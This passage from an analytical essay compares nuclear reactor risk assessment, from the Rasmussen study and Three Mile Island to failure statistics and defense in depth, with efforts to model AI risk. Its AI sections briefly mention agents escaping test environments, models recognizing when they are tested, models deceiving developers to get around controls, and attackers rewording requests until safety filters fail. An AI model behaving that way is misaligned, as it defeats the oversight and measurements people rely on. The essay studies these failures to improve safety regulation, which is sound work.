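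This test is more useful than asking whether a list is complete, because analysts can collect evidence for it. Lewis and colleagues had evidence of two kinds. In the three years since the study came out, nobody had shown that a new sequence doubled or tripled the estimated risk. American reactors had also run for several hundred reactor-years, long enough that near misses of an unlisted kind should have started to appear if the study had missed a large risk. The group knew of only one possible case, a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Some members concluded that unlisted sequences might multiply the risk by a small factor at most. Others had what the report calls a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could add up so many known and unknown sequences with the confidence the study needed.

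The NRC accepted the review. In January 1979 its chairman, Joseph Hendrie, sent Congress a policy statement (Hendrie (1979) is the covering letter). In it, the commissioners withdrew their endorsement of the study's executive summary and said they no longer regarded its estimate of overall risk as reliable. They still supported wider use of PRA. Staff could use it to compare the importance of accident sequences or designs, but could not make its absolute probabilities the main basis for a regulatory decision.

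People drew different conclusions from this. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television program broadcast that month, Lewis said that the safety of reactors was less certain than people had thought, but not necessarily worse. Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that with so much uncertainty, one could not rule out that reactors were unsafe. Representative Morris Udall, who had pressed for the review, thought that Rasmussen had tried to quantify things that nobody could quantify. John Taylor of Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, was unworried because his industry relied on detailed standards, inspections and several levels of backup equipment rather than on Rasmussen's method.

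Taylor's point weakens the argument against using reactor tools for AI. Dozens of American reactors had licenses by 1979, though nobody had a trustworthy list of the ways they could fail. Only probabilistic risk assessment strictly needed a long list of failure modes. Licensing and defense in depth had already operated for two decades with a short list and a good deal of caution.

### A listed accident at Three Mile Island

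On March 28, 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, pumps supplying water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island stopped. The backup pumps delivered no water at first because of a maintenance error. As pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened to let out steam, then stuck open. A light in the control room went out, which meant only that the valve had been sent the signal to close, but operators believed that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours.

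Emergency pumps started automatically, as designed. But a gauge made the system appear too full, and operators had learned to avoid overfilling it. They cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. If they had left the pumps alone, the core would have survived despite the stuck valve.

The accident at Three Mile Island was a small loss of coolant made worse by human error, a kind of accident that Rasmussen's team had flagged four years earlier. Six months before it happened, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect these findings. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, and operators there had also interfered with the emergency pumps. Nothing serious followed, because the plant was running at 9 percent power and somebody closed a second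 valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in a memo that the same event at full power could well uncover the core. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility independently spotted the problem. None of their warnings reached the people who operated Three Mile Island.

How much credit the list deserves depends on how specific we expect it to be. It included the accident in broad terms, as a small leak followed by loss of emergency cooling. But as Bartel points out, Rasmussen's team had no sequence in which operators misread a gauge and turned off pumps they needed. The team had also studied a Westinghouse reactor with different steam generators, so its trees did not apply directly. An analyst can pass Lewis's test with broad categories and still give a plant's crew nothing they can use.

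The Three Mile Island accident is weak evidence against listing failure modes in advance, because better use of the existing list might have prevented it by directing training and research toward small leaks. It is stronger evidence that a regulator can have a good list and regulate from a worse one. License applicants had to analyze accidents in which one piece of important equipment failed, and the NRC concentrated on large pipe breaks, but the accident involved a small leak and several things going wrong at once.

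The containment building held even though no one had predicted this exact sequence. A thick wall contains steam whether it comes from a stuck valve or a broken pipe. For defense in depth to work, designers need to know roughly what a barrier has to withstand, but not every path by which an accident could reach it.

After the accident, regulators and companies took PRA far more seriously. The nuclear industry began to use it to assess safety, according to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), and in 1981 the NRC issued a fault tree handbook, as Lewis's group had wanted. Researchers extended PRA to fires, earthquakes and floods, and to accidents during shutdown and low-power operation, which Rasmussen's team had left out by considering only plants at full power. In 2015 Robert Budnitz, who had been a member of Lewis's group, said that the original study had missed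 no important accident sequences. That verdict is generous, because his own group had doubted that fires and earthquakes contributed as little as the study claimed. But those doubts were mostly about the size of risks the study had listed, and the list itself has held up well.

The list even covered the essentials of the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. Few people had prepared for a tsunami of that size, but it caused a failure already on the list by cutting off the power that kept the cores cool. In 1975, Rasmussen's team identified the loss of all power as an important route to a core melt, and the NRC made a rule about it in 1988.

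### Why an AI list has no natural end

A harmful outcome from general-purpose AI might be a stolen database, a disease outbreak, a rigged election or an AI agent that its developer can no longer shut down. These outcomes have no physical step in common, so analysts can't work backward from a single event the way reactor analysts can from melted fuel. They can choose one outcome and trace its causes, but they lack the reactor analysts' way of knowing when they have chosen enough outcomes.

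General-purpose AI systems also have no fixed number of uses. A power reactor has one job, making heat, and everything else that happens in it is a disturbance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public catalog of AI risks, to illustrate how broad the field is. The catalog's many entries vary widely, and many overlap. This complicates PRA because analysts who add up overlapping entries count some accidents twice while missing others.

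A fault tree also needs parts with assigned functions, and a model's weights have no assigned functions. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a model with a power grid, where an analyst can see how the generators, transformers and breakers connect and can then combine their failure rates.

The equipment around a model does have assigned functions, so an engineer could draw a reasonable fault tree for the filters that screen requests, the permissions that limit what an agent can access and the alarms that alert staff. That tree would include the event "the model tries to do something harmful." The engineer could not break this event down into failures of individual parts, as they could for a diesel generator with a starter and a cooling system.

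Wisakanto and colleagues go further and argue that a model can fail in ways its designers never considered, for instance by satisfying its goal in an unintended way. They suggest that, to a traditional risk analyst, this is like a control system whose logic might rewrite itself while running. The comparison is too strong for a model whose weights stay fixed in use, but it is closer to the truth for an agent that keeps a memory, writes its own programs and, unlike a stuck reactor valve, searches for a way around each obstacle.

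Finally, most harms from AI pass through people. Jackson and colleagues treat a capability as a source of risk. Whether it leads to harm depends on what attackers want, which targets they choose and how well those targets defend themselves. The same skill at finding software flaws can help a company fix its products or a thief break into them. Attackers and defenders respond to each other, so a tree that describes this year's attacks may be wrong next year. People complicated Rasmussen's trees as well, but often by reducing the risk. Lewis and colleagues thought the study had overstated some risks because it did not account for plant crews improvising, as they did successfully during the Browns Ferry fire.

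### AI risk models under the Lewis test

Researchers have tried to build lists for AI anyway. Wisakanto and colleagues start from a system's features, since they can't start from its parts. They sort these features, or aspects, into capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (what the system can act on, such as a web browser or a bank account) and the areas of society the system could affect. An assessor goes through the categories and asks what harm each feature could cause, both when the system is good at something and when it is bad at it. The assessor then traces paths forward from features to harms and backward from harms to features. The assessor assigns each path a likelihood and a severity, each as a band spanning about a factor of ten rather than an exact figure, and records the reasons. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

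Tracing paths in both directions resembles combining event trees with fault trees, and it should find hazards that an assessor would miss by starting from those in the news. It also leaves a record that a reviewer can challenge, which Lewis and colleagues found sorely lacking in WASH-1400. But examining every category does not show that the assessor has found every hazard in it. Wisakanto and colleagues describe their own procedure as sampling the space of hazards, and recommend a generous allowance for unknown ones. The bands also make omissions harder to detect, because adding a missed hazard that doubled the total risk might not change any entry on the report card.

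Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, focus on how developers combine scenarios and estimates. Developers mostly publish scores on tests of dangerous abilities. These scores are inputs to a risk calculation, which should produce a likelihood and an amount of harm. Other researchers write detailed scenarios without numbers. Touzet and colleagues want analysts to lay out each path from hazard to harm first and then estimate every step, including how the steps depend on each other. Otherwise, they argue, analysts quantify whatever is easy to measure. WASH-1400 brought this method to reactors, and it is valuable for AI too because it can show that an obscure failure, like that of a check valve in a reactor, matters more than the disaster everyone is talking about. It does not reveal paths that analysts have failed to think of.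 Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that the published scenarios are not comprehensive, tend to stay within one area such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and usually skip part of the path to harm.

The most developed numerical example is a set of models of AI-assisted cyberattacks by Barrett and colleagues, based on a method by Murray and colleagues. As Jackson and colleagues describe them, the models break an attack into steps and estimate how AI changes four things: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. In outline:

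expected damage per year = attackers × attacks per attacker per year × probability that every step succeeds × damage per successful attack

A modest improvement at every step of an attack can greatly increase the total harm, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 200 attackers each make five attempts a year, an attempt requires five steps, each step succeeds half the time, and a successful attempt costs the victim $1 million. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or about 0.031, so attackers cause about $31 million of damage a year. If an AI system raises the chance of success at each step from 0.5 to 0.6, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.078, and the damage rises to about $78 million a year, two and a half times as much.

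In the real models, experts (and in some runs AI systems playing experts) use scores on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, to estimate each factor. A computer then draws many random values from the ranges they give to produce a range for annual damage. The analysts found that AI helps attackers in every type of attack they modeled. In some types it gave attackers new abilities, while in others it allowed more attacks or made them easier for beginners.

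Multiplying the probabilities of the steps assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models make this assumption and that it is rarely justified, since an AI system that can write malware can probably also help the malware avoid detection. In the invented example, if an attacker who manages one step always manages the other four, the chance of success is 0.5 instead of 0.031, which is 16 times as high. The work of checking for such links grows quickly, because five factors have 10 possible pairs and ten have 45.

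Even with perfect numbers, a model like this adds up only the attacks that someone chose to include. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, conclude that many AI risk models in effect give lower bounds on the risk. Researchers have no agreed test of whether a set of scenarios is sufficient, even for cyberattacks, where they have good catalogs of what attackers do. For loss of control over AI, they have hardly any history to start from. A lower bound can show which defense would help most, and several imperfect models may agree on that ranking while disagreeing widely about the total, but it can't show that a system is safe enough. The NRC made almost the same distinction for its staff in January 1979, when it allowed comparisons between accident sequences but restricted the use of absolute probabilities.

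Jackson and colleagues state the contrast with reactors more strongly. They write that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can clearly specify and bound the ways a system fails, and that "this condition does not hold for frontier AI systems." Their judgment is more credible because several of them, including Wisakanto, Papadatos and Murray, build risk models for AI themselves. They seem right about AI but too optimistic about reactors, since Lewis's group thought that a complete list of failures was impossible for a reactor as well. Reactor analysts did better because they could use the physics of melting fuel and years of operation without unfamiliar near misses to argue that their omissions were small. None of the AI risk models comes with a comparable argument.

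AI researchers could borrow part of that reasoning by checking whether each new incident matches a scenario written down beforehand. If nearly all incidents do, the lists probably capture most of what is happening, and if many do not, something large may be missing. The agents that escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 would broadly match, since Wisakanto and colleagues had written a year earlier about AI systems that find and exploit weaknesses on their own. But Jackson and colleagues warn that incident reports are selective and often omit what the AI system did. A good record with one generation of models might also be weak evidence about the next, which may have new capabilities.

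Developers could shorten the list of failure modes by restricting what the system can do. If a model can only read invoices and enter an amount in a form, an analyst has a fair chance of listing the ways it could cause serious harm. If the same model has a web browser, a company's passwords and instructions to be helpful, the analyst needs a far longer list. A safety case for one stated use might therefore pass the Lewis test even if an assessment of the whole model would fail. Such restrictions would not help much with models whose main selling point is that customers can use them for anything.

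A regulator could also do what reactor regulators did before they had PRA, and require developers to withstand a short list of named events. For AI, these might include an attempt to steal the weights, a request for help with a biological weapon, and an agent that tries to leave its test environment. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they examined, from nuclear power to finance, combine fixed requirements like these with probability estimates. They doubt, however, that anyone can give firm guarantees about models that nobody fully understands. The list could be incomplete as long as the regulator kept revising it as warnings came in, which the NRC failed to do after the valve stuck open at Davis-Besse.

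## Failure rates that can be measured

Once analysts have listed the ways a plant can fail, they need to know how often each failure happens. Reactors meet this condition for their parts but hardly at all for the whole plant. Pumps and valves break often enough, across enough similar plants, for engineers to count the failures. Core damage is so rare that analysts have to infer its rate from the failure rates of the parts, and they have little operating experience to check the result against.

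### Parts and near misses

Two hundred emergency diesel generators that each start once a month for a test make 24,000 starts in ten years. If one start in 100 fails, engineers have 240 failures to study, and chance would rarely move their estimate of the failure rate by more than about 13 percent. Diesels differ in age and upkeep, so the average may not fit a particular machine, but engineers have enough data to tell whether the rate is nearer one in 100 or one in 10,000.

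The NRC gathered much of this data. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes how the agency collected records of breakdowns and of how long reactors had been operating. Both are needed because a failure rate is the number of failures divided by the operating time or the number of attempts.

The NRC also examines near misses. For a 1982 study, analysts screened 19,400 reports that plant operators had filed between 1969 and 1979. They reviewed 529 closely and identified 169 precursors, events that could have been the first steps toward core damage. For the most serious ones, they calculated how likely core damage had become, given what had already gone wrong. Three Mile Island ranked first, at 100 percent, and the Browns Ferry fire ranked second.

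Good data on individual parts has not led the NRC and the industry to agree on estimates for whole plants. Lochbaum, who wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, compared the NRC's and the industry's estimates for the ten worst events of that period. The industry's figures averaged 11.8 percent of the NRC's. For ten serious violations after 2000, they averaged 12.7 percent, and he concluded that decades of extra data had barely narrowed the gap.

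Lochbaum's averages obscure some progress. The first ten events included Three Mile Island, where both sides put the risk at 100 percent, so the other nine must have averaged about 2 percent. The gap therefore shrank from roughly fiftyfold to eightfold. Lochbaum also chose violations that the NRC had rated as serious, so his sample favors cases where the agency's estimate was high. Even so, an eightfold disagreement about the same event at the same plant is far too large for the estimates to count as measurements.

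### Why nobody can confirm the rate for a whole plant

Suppose that a reactor has a probability p of core damage each year. The chance that n reactor-years pass without an accident is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

Statisticians usually reject a value of p if it would have produced such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the highest value they cannot reject is:

upper bound on p ≈ 3 / n

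The NRC's benchmark for core damage is one in 10,000 per reactor-year. Confirming it with 95 percent confidence would require 30,000 reactor-years without an accident. The German reactor safety organization GRS counts 415 reactors in operation worldwide, which would take 72 years to accumulate that much experience. A single accident in that time would raise the requirement to about 47,000 reactor-years, or 114 years.

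Many claimed failure rates are much lower than one in 10,000. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, an industry overview, the best plants now operating have a calculated core damage frequency of about one in a million per reactor per year. Confirming that would take the present fleet more than 7,000 years. Downer and Ramana (2020) argue in *Empires built on sand* that this difficulty sets reactor safety estimates apart from most engineering claims. They say people trust engineers about bridges largely because they can see that bridges stay up, and extend that trust to reactor estimates that no comparable experience supports.

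### The dispute over failed shutdowns

An argument that began in 1969 shows how widely untestable estimates can differ. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, worried that reactors would fail to shut down when something else went wrong. According to Wellock, each plant had a disturbance that required a shutdown about once a year, and Epler estimated that the shutdown system would fail about once in 1,000 attempts. A fleet of 1,000 reactors would then have about one such failure a year.

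General Electric put the probability of failure at 2.4 in 10¹⁵, or about one in 400 trillion. At that rate, the same fleet would average one failure in roughly 400 billion years. No test record could have supported this estimate, because the 3/n rule would require more than a quadrillion shutdowns without a failure.

A number that small can come only from multiplying the failure rates of parts as if the parts failed independently. General Electric had done this before. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) cites a 1966 assessment in which the company got a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per year by assuming that each of three major subsystems failed once in 100 years. Epler's estimate allowed for common-cause failures, such as the kind of manufacturing defect that had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

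Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called General Electric's estimate "nonsense." The agency's staff used one in 1,000, and other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave figures between one in 100 and one in 10,000. But the staff then set an informal goal that nobody could check. They wanted no more than one major accident per million reactor-years, and no more than one per 10 million from any single cause, such as a failed shutdown. Wellock points out that establishing the second figure would take generations of operating experience.

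A few thousand shutdowns were eventually enough to discredit the lower estimate of one in 400 trillion, though they could never have confirmed it. In June 1980, 76 of the 185 control rods at one of General Electric's own reactors, at Browns Ferry, failed to go in fully when operators shut it down. In February 1983, the automatic shutdown system at the Salem plant in New Jersey, a Westinghouse design, failed twice in four days, and operators had to shut the reactor down by hand. The NRC made a rule about such failures the next year.

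### The accident record

The same asymmetry applies to core damage. The case for using reactor regulation as a model for AI assumes that it kept severe accidents rare, and one such accident can weaken that assumption much more than a year without one can support it.

Nuclear accidents are hard to count. Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *How safe is nuclear power?*, found that the International Atomic Energy Agency had no public list of them, so they used data from the *Guardian* newspaper and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool. Raju listed the commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel had melted: two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986), Greifswald in East Germany (1989) and three at Fukushima (2011).

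The World Nuclear Association puts total commercial experience at over 20,000 reactor-years. Dividing 20,000 by the number of accidents gives:

| What counts | Accidents | Reactor-years per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 6,700 |
| The same, with Fukushima's reactors counted separately | 5 | 4,000 |
| Raju's list, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 3,300 |
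| Raju's list, with Fukushima's reactors counted separately | 8 | 2,500 |

Rose and Sweeting's own estimate, one in 3,704, falls inside this range. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* gives a higher rate, one in 1,900, but its ten accidents include several at experimental reactors, so that rate is a poor guide to commercial plants. With 415 reactors running, the table implies a core damage accident somewhere in the world every 6 to 16 years, compared with every 24 years under the NRC's benchmark.

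Whether the world's reactors have missed the benchmark of one accident in 10,000 reactor-years depends on whether the smaller accidents are counted. Without them, there were three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, which is statistically compatible with a true rate between one in 2,300 and one in 32,000, a range that includes the benchmark. With them, there were six, and the range is one in 1,500 to one in 9,100, which just excludes it. The first accident at Saint-Laurent melted about 50 kilograms of fuel, whereas analysts who calculate core damage frequencies usually have in mind damage to a large part of the core. The evidence that reactors missed the benchmark is therefore suggestive but not strong.

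American power reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years with one core damage accident at a commercial plant of standard design. That record alone can't determine the core damage rate, because it is compatible with any rate from one accident per 900 reactor-years to one per 200,000.

The most optimistic predictions fit the accident record much worse. Raju compared the record up to 2012 with manufacturers' predictions for new designs, including one accident in 1.4 million reactor-years for Areva's EPR and one in 2 million for Westinghouse's AP1000. If the fleet had been that safe, the expected number of accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would have been about 0.01. Raju put the probability that Areva's figure was right at 5 in 10²⁴, or 3 in 10¹⁶ after allowing for steady improvement in safety.

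Those tiny probabilities overstate the case, because Raju's version with improvement assumed that reactors had become at most 50 times safer since the first commercial ones, and designers claim far more. According to the World Nuclear Association, the calculated frequency of a large release of radioactivity fell by a factor of 1,600 between the earliest designs and the newest. Someone who believes that figure has no reason to accept Raju's limit, though the figure comes from PRA, the method in dispute. The new designs have run for well under 100 reactor-years, which is only enough to show that their core damage rate is below a few percent a year. The operating record refutes the claim that reactors in general have had a one-in-a-million annual risk of an accident, but the new designs remain almost untested.

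### Whether each accident was an exception

The sociologist John Downer thinks that the industry and its regulators have avoided learning this from the record. Downer (2013), in *Disowning Fukushima*, identifies four ways in which people protect risk calculations from accidents:

- They deny that the calculation failed. The plant was never meant to survive so large a tsunami, so the accident was "beyond design basis."
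- They treat the plant as unrepresentative, because it was old or because it was Japanese.
- They blame people for breaking rules that the calculation had assumed they would follow.
- They admit that the calculation was wrong but say that experts have since corrected it.

Each defense can be true, but Downer objects that people use them after every accident. In *Fukushima and the institutional invisibility of nuclear disaster*, he notes that Western experts blamed Chernobyl on Soviet practices, while Soviet accounts had blamed Three Mile Island on weak Western safety culture and held that such an accident was impossible in the USSR. Anyone who says that reactors are safe except against the events at Fukushima is also claiming that engineers have anticipated everything else, but fixing the most recently discovered flaw does not show how many remain.

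Excluding an accident because the plant was unusual is statistically valid only if the operating years of similar plants are excluded too. Someone who excludes Chernobyl because of its design should also exclude the hundreds of reactor-years that other reactors of that design ran without a disaster. People who exclude accidents rarely make this second correction, so the accident rate they calculate is too low.

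The industry replies that designs and practice improved after each accident. The World Nuclear Association compares nuclear power with aviation, where investigators study every crash and airlines have become extremely safe as a result. If that is right, nuclear accidents should have become less frequent, and they appear to have. Five of the six accidents on Raju's list happened by the end of 1989, in roughly the first 5,100 reactor-years. Only Fukushima has happened in the roughly 15,000 reactor-years since. The accident rate fell by a factor of about fifteen, or five if Fukushima counts as three accidents.

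Rose and Sweeting looked for such a learning effect and found little or none, depending on which accident data they used. With so few events, adding or removing one accident can change the result. ISHN's *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* describes a larger study of more than 200 nuclear accidents of all sizes, which found that accidents had become substantially less frequent. But the researchers, at the University of Sussex and ETH Zurich, thought that disasters on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima were more likely than not to happen once or twice a century.

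The repairs seem to have helped, as the industry argues, but Downer seems right that no list of repairs can justify a figure like one in a million. The evidence therefore supports only a weaker version of the premise that regulation kept severe accidents rare. Core damage has been rare, and probably more so since 1990, but perhaps not as rare as regulators intended. The record also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from regulation and how much from owners who had watched others lose their plants.

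Nobody can measure the rate of catastrophic accidents for either a reactor or a general-purpose AI system. Reactor analysts have an advantage because they can measure the failure rates of individual parts and have a reasonable way of combining them into an estimate for the whole reactor.

### Parts, trials and failures in AI

Safeguards outside the model are the easiest part of an AI system to measure. For a filter that blocks requests for help with making a weapon, a trial is one such request, and a failure is a request that gets through. If testers send 10,000 and the filter blocks them all, the 3/n rule gives a failure rate below 3 in 10,000. But the rule assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, and attackers keep changing the wording until something works, then share it. Unlike a diesel generator, a filter could pass every test one week and fail against almost every serious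 attacker the next.

For the model itself, a trial might be one task carried out by an agent, and a failure might be a forbidden action, such as using a password without authorization. The choice of trial affects how good the result looks, and a developer could truthfully publish the failure rate per action or per task. If an agent takes 1,000 actions per task and one action in a million is a serious failure, about one task in 1,000 goes seriously wrong.

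AI developers can collect trials far faster than reactor operators can. If an agent carries out 10 million tasks a day, one day without a serious failure shows that the rate of serious failures is below 3 in 10 million tasks. Developers could therefore measure the rates of many common and moderately rare failures better than engineers can measure the failure rate of a valve.

The advantage disappears for the rarest accidents, because more use creates more chances for an accident as well as more evidence. At 10 million tasks a day, a failure rate of 3 in 10 million would still allow three serious failures a day. To show that the agent causes fewer than one catastrophe in ten years across all its uses, the developer needs about 30 years without one, no matter how many tasks the agent performs each day. The same calculation applies to reactors, where confirming a rate of no more than one accident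 in 24 years would take 72 years without an accident.

Developers can get around this limit by running tasks in simulated settings where a failure hurts nobody. Nuclear engineers have no equivalent, since they can't run a million test reactors to measure how often they melt down. But the simulated results apply to real use only if the model behaves the same way there, which is hard to assume because some models can recognize when they are being tested.

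A power reactor runs for decades, while a developer may replace an AI model within months. A few months is long enough to measure a failure that happens once in a million tasks, but evidence about much rarer failures has to come from several generations of models combined. Newer models may be better at following instructions and also better at finding ways around a safeguard, so the record from older models could overstate or understate their failure rate.

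Downer accepts that reliability calculations for airliners have proved accurate, but argues that aviation engineers achieve this by methods highly specific to their field. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, mostly in designs that stay in service for decades, so an airliner's past record largely applies to the design that will fly tomorrow. AI developers also have a great many trials, but they replace their systems too often for past records to apply as well to future ones.

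Reactor analysts face a milder version of the problem when they use old data for a new plant. They can do this for valves because new valves are much like old ones. An AI developer could test whether earlier models' records are also a good guide to a new model by using them to forecast how often it will fail in specified ways, publishing the forecast before release, and comparing it with the results. If the forecasts were accurate for several generations in a row, the objection that old records are a poor guide would be much weaker, at least for failures common enough to measure.

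### AI incidents and the duty to report them

The main public records of AI failures are collections of incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a monitor that finds incidents in the news automatically. Editors of the AI Incident Database, who gather cases mostly from news reports, logged 233 incidents for 2024, 56 percent more than for 2023. The increase could mean that AI became more dangerous, that more people used it or that journalists paid more attention. Researchers can't calculate a failure rate from the database alone because it doesn't record how often AI is used.

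The agent escapes disclosed since the summer of 2026 are closer to what reactor analysts call precursors. They show that escapes can happen. To estimate how often they happen, an analyst would need to know how many agents ran under similar conditions, how many tried to escape, and how many of those attempts a safeguard stopped.

Current law requires only some of this. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, but it does not have to give the number of runs.

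The California law also sets a high threshold. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke out of a test environment and attacked another company's computers might meet neither description.

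The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. An accompanying voluntary code of practice sets deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An attack by an escaped agent would fit this scheme better than California's. But like California's, the European rules concentrate on events that have already done serious harm.

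Most of those 19,400 reports from American reactor operators were about events that injured nobody. The NRC could calculate failure rates from them because it also knew how long each reactor had run. An AI regulator that wanted failure rates would have to require developers to report escapes that did no damage, attempts that a safeguard stopped, and the number of runs in which nothing happened.

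## Safety barriers that fail independently

By the 3/n rule, a tester needs about three million uses without a failure to show that a safeguard fails less than once in a million uses, but only 300 to show that it fails less than once in 100. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 uses, and they fail independently, all three will fail together once in a million uses. Defense in depth can therefore let engineers establish a failure rate too low to measure directly by combining rates they can measure. This requires that whatever defeats one safeguard usually leaves the others working, a condition that reactors have only partly met.

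### Barriers and levels

Engineers at Hanford had multiple "lines of defense" during the Second World War. The NRC's *Defense in Depth*, a short history of the term, says these included sealed fuel, shielding walls, backup cooling and a "last ditch" device that would have destroyed the reactor to save its operators. AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg applied the phrase "defense in depth" to civilian reactors in a 1965 letter to Congress.

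A water-cooled reactor has four physical barriers between its radioactive material and the public. The uranium fuel is a ceramic that traps most of the radioactive fragments. Metal cladding seals the fuel, the steel vessel and pipes of the cooling circuit enclose the cladding, and the containment building encloses the circuit. But a loss of cooling can damage all four. The cladding oxidizes, the fuel melts, molten fuel can melt through the vessel, and steam and hydrogen can overload the containment.

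For this reason, engineers also protect the barriers themselves. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), groups the protective measures into five levels. The last column of the table below gives an example for a plant that loses its connection to the grid.

| Level | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation | Several well-maintained lines connect the plant to the grid |
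| 2 | Detect and correct a disturbance | Automatic controls switch the plant to another line |
| 3 | Control an accident that the plant was designed for | The reactor shuts down, and diesels power the cooling pumps |
| 4 | Limit a severe accident | The crew connects portable pumps or releases pressure through a filter |
| 5 | Protect people outside the plant | Authorities evacuate the area |

Failures at one level, or even at several, should not spread to the next. The IAEA adds that having several elements of defense does not justify running a plant with one missing. Independent levels are not feasible for a few events, such as the steel pressure vessel suddenly bursting, after which engineers could not count on any later system to cool the fuel. They try instead to make a burst extremely unlikely by choosing the steel carefully, adding safety margins and inspecting the vessel regularly.

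Within a level, American rules require a safety system to do its job even if any one of its components fails. This single-failure rule is why a plant has at least two emergency diesels. Two identical diesels provide redundancy but not diversity, which requires equipment of different kinds. In *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) explain that a ship with four fairly reliable engines is less likely to lose all power than a ship with one excellent engine, and that mixing steam and diesel engines makes a total loss even less likely.

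Diversity, which means using different types of machine for the same job, protects against mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance that can affect every identical machine. It does not protect against fire or flood, since a flooded basement can disable two machines of different types. Engineers rely on distance and walls for those hazards, but two identical diesel generators in separate buildings can still both receive bad fuel.

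Machines that look diverse may also share parts. At the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, some backup water pumps ran on electric motors and another ran on steam. In 1998 pumps of both types failed because of their packing, the material that seals a pump's shaft. The NRC's handbook for risk analysts uses this case to show that diverse equipment can still have a common-cause failure.

The NRC treats defense in depth as central but has never settled what the term means. Its 2014 strategic plan defined it as "successive compensatory measures," while the glossary on its website describes it as "multiple independent and redundant layers." Only the glossary mentions independence. Drouin and colleagues found that NRC documents had used and defined the term inconsistently over the years, and they cite an earlier NRC task force that found no guidance on how much defense in depth is enough. According to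 the NRC's *Defense-in-Depth Observations and Detailed History*, the agency's experts agree more about its purpose, which is to make up for gaps in engineers' knowledge. An AI developer that promises defense in depth has therefore not promised much until it says what the layers are and how independent they are. The developer also can't adopt an agreed test of how much is enough from reactor regulators, because they don't have one.

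### How much a third diesel helps

The simplest way to calculate the effect of shared causes is the beta-factor model. It divides a machine's failures into those that affect it alone and a fraction, beta (β), whose cause disables every machine in the group. If each machine fails with probability Q:

probability that two machines both fail = ((1 − β) × Q)² + β × Q

In the earlier example, each diesel failed with probability 0.03, so both failed with probability 0.0009 if they were independent. If 5 percent of each diesel's failures are shared, the result is:

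(0.95 × 0.03)² + 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0008 + 0.0015 = 0.0023

The core damage frequency from this sequence rises from 9 to 23 in a million per year. Adding more diesels helps far less than the independent calculation suggests:

| Number of diesels | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if 5 percent of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.0009 | 0.0023 |
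| 3 | 0.000027 | 0.0015 |
| 4 | 0.0000008 | 0.0015 |

A third diesel would make a total failure about 33 times less likely if the diesels failed independently. With shared failures, it reduces the chance by only about a third, and a fourth diesel barely reduces it further. The chance that all the diesels fail stays above 0.0015 no matter how many identical ones the plant installs.

The beta-factor model underestimates the benefit of a third diesel because it assumes that a shared cause always disables the whole group. A botched repair may disable only two machines out of three. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, report averages for many kinds of reactor equipment. In groups of two, a shared cause disabled both machines in about 2 percent of failures between 1997 and 2015, down from 4 percent between 1991 and 2005. In groups of three, a shared cause disabled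 all three machines in only about 0.5 percent of failures.

The NRC uses a more detailed model that counts partial failures separately. With the newer averages, that model gives a chance of about 0.0015 that two diesels both fail and 0.00019 that three all fail. Adding the third diesel therefore makes a total failure about eight times less likely. That is a much larger benefit than the beta-factor model predicts, but only a quarter of what independence would bring.

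The averages come from the NRC's database, which contains 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021, or about ten a year. But it includes only failures of machines in the same system at the same plant, and excludes faults that come from other equipment. If two working diesels are useless because a shared switchboard has flooded, the event does not count toward the 2 percent, so analysts have to include it elsewhere in the fault tree.

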